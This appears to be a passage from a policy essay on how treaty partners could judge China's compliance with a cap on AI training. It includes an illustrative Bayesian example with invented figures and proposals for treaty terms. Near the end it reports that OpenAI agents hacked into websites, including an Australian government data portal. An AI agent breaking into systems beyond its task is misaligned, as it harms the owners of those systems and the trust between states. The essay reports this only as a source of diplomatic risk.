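An official order is easiest to recognise when several companies act at once. When Alibaba withheld the weights of its best model in spring 2026, its rivals continued to publish model weights, which is evidence against a general order at that time. But officials can also instruct a single company by telephone, and the timing would not reveal that.

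Even a confirmed order would not show why officials gave it. They might fear an accident or want to keep China's best models from foreigners. A partner could tell these motives apart by checking whether the restriction also applies inside China, since a model too dangerous for foreign customers is presumably too dangerous for Chinese ones. The commerce ministry gave safety reasons for the licensing rules it drafted in October, but the rules cover only exports, so a wish to keep an advantage explains them at least as well as a concern about accidents does.

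Concern about risk is the hardest motive for restraint to establish, because a company that can't train a bigger model has reason to claim that it chose not to. A threshold published in advance would help. If Zhipu had published a list in 2025 of the capabilities that would make it stop, and then stopped when a model reached one, outsiders could at least compare the decision with the promise.

### A worked example

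The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that China has agreed to a cap on training and that a treaty partner considers three possibilities:

- **Committed:** Beijing intends to keep the cap and to enforce it on its own companies (probability 0.3).
- **Unable:** Chinese developers mostly lack the chips to exceed the cap, so Beijing's intentions make no difference yet (0.5).
- **Waiting:** Beijing will keep the cap until breaking it pays (0.2).

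A year passes and nobody detects a training run above the cap. The partner thinks this had a probability of 0.95 if China is committed, 0.9 if it is unable and 0.8 if it is waiting. Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting probability by the matching figure and then divide by the total:

0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285

0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

Dividing 0.285 by the total of 0.895 gives about 0.32. A quiet year raises the partner's estimate only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32, because all three kinds of China would probably have produced one.

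Suppose instead that a Chinese regulator stops a leading domestic developer that had the chips for a run above the cap and was about to start it. A committed government might well have to do this at some point, so the partner gives it a probability of 0.3. If China is generally short of chips, few companies could start such a run, and Beijing would have little reason to look for one (0.02). A waiting government would rarely hold back a leading domestic developer (0.05). Multiplying these by the prior probabilities gives 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, so the probability that the government is committed rises to 0.09 ÷ 0.11, or about 0.82.

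| Possibility | Start | After a quiet year | After a regulator stops a champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Unable | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Waiting | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The second result depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that a waiting government would stop a company. Such a government might stop one for show, to win trust or more chips. If the partner uses 0.2 instead, the probability that China is committed rises only to 0.64. The partner should therefore consider how much Beijing gave up by intervening. Stopping DeepSeek would be much more convincing than stopping a minor company.

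If the regulator stops nobody, the probability that the government is committed falls only from 0.30 to about 0.24, because a committed government may never need to act in public. A telephone call would be enough, or the companies might obey without one.

There is no public record of a Chinese regulator stopping a training run because the model would be dangerous. Beijing has overruled its AI companies several times, as with the H200 chips and the sale of Manus to Meta, but it did so to build up Chinese industry or keep technology at home. A government that planned to break a treaty cap would do the same, so these cases are very weak evidence that China would comply with one.

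### When a request for restraint looks like containment

Many Chinese commentators see American calls for restraint as an attempt to hold China back. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator in Beijing, told the Global Times that Amodei wants China's cooperation while he openly tries to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at a Shenzhen institute, said that once Americans describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". In November China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against stretching the idea of national security too far and building technological barriers, according to Elbalad.

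Xiao is right that Anthropic would profit if its Chinese competitors slowed down, but that doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger. Xiang's argument is stronger, since the essay does ask for both things. In comments to the Associated Press, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to computing power.

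Chip controls also make Chinese restraint harder to interpret. In the worked example, "unable" has the largest probability, partly because of American policy. If the partner knew that Chinese developers had enough chips to break the cap, it could rule out "unable". The probabilities of the other two explanations would become 0.6 and 0.4, and a quiet year, in which China had the chips but didn't use them to break the cap, would raise "committed" to 0.64.

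But a waiting government could use those same chips to break the cap. Amodei's position makes sense because a shortage of chips limits training whether or not Beijing is sincere. Under it, though, Beijing gets nothing for agreeing to a limit and cannot show that it would keep one. Selling chips on condition of inspections would be a compromise, but sales would have to start small so that a broken promise would not be a disaster.

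### Treaty terms when motives mix

A treaty can reduce the need to guess at motives, most simply by making each state answerable for every developer on its territory, private or not, as the draft treaty on superintelligence does. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which China joined in 1983, similarly makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those carried out by private companies, and requires them to authorise and supervise those companies.

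Requiring states to report only the training runs on their own territory would leave a gap, because Chinese developers also train abroad. If ByteDance trained a model in a rented Malaysian data centre, Malaysia would have to report the run but might know very little about it. The treaty should therefore also make states answerable for the foreign runs of companies headquartered there. Some runs would then need two reports, but that is better than missing one.

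States should also have to punish violations at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make the banned activities a crime for people on their territory. China would need a similar rule for training runs, and it should forbid any public body to reimburse a company for its fine. Publishing each penalty would give partners the kind of evidence that moved the estimate to 0.82 in the example.

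An annex could list the companies and the ministry responsible for each. If a notice did not arrive, partners would know which ministry to contact, and officials in Beijing could not pass the question from one ministry to another. The annex would also have to cover the army and the Ministry of State Security. Otherwise Beijing could comply with the treaty's wording while moving a prohibited project from Alibaba to a military laboratory. The list would quickly go out of date, so the cap would have to apply to unlisted companies too.

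Finally, the other side would have to accept the same duties, or Chinese regulators would have little reason to enforce theirs. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) shows one way to draft such terms, in which an American and a Chinese author each suggest steps that both countries could take. Washington may now be the harder side to persuade. At the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and the White House accord that American developers signed in September isn't enforceable. If Washington offered only its companies' voluntary promises, Beijing could offer the commitments of December 2024 in return, and neither side would have given up anything.

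### Excuses and false accusations

Beijing could use its companies' independence as an excuse. If DeepSeek broke the cap, Chinese diplomats could correctly say that it is a private company whose founder casts almost all the votes. If the state were answerable for its companies, their independence would not excuse the breach, but partners would still have to decide how hard to respond. If officials had known about the training run, partners would have good reason to doubt the excuse, because Chinese companies have quickly given way when officials insisted.

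Treating every company's breach as state policy is also a mistake, and Beijing has come close to making it. Stan points out that the commerce ministry answered Amodei's essay, a chief executive's personal post, as though it were White House policy. In a more dangerous case, OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington could assure Beijing that China was not under deliberate attack if such agents got into Chinese infrastructure. Washington would want Beijing to believe that a company had made a mistake, and it can hardly ask for that if it never believes the same about a Chinese company.

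A government that expects punishment for whatever its companies do also has a reason to hide their breaches, but if it can limit the damage by reporting them, it has a reason to look for them.

One solution is to base the response on what the government does after the breach. For the unannounced training run, the treaty could give Beijing thirty days to stop the developer, hand over the training records and impose the penalty. Its partners would treat the breach as the company's if Beijing met that deadline, and as Beijing's own if it didn't. A third breach within a few years would count as the state's in any case, because by then Beijing would be either unable or unwilling to control its developers.

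Beijing could cheat under this rule by ordering a training run and then punishing the company that obeyed. That might work once, but other developers would notice and be slower to obey the next telephoned order.
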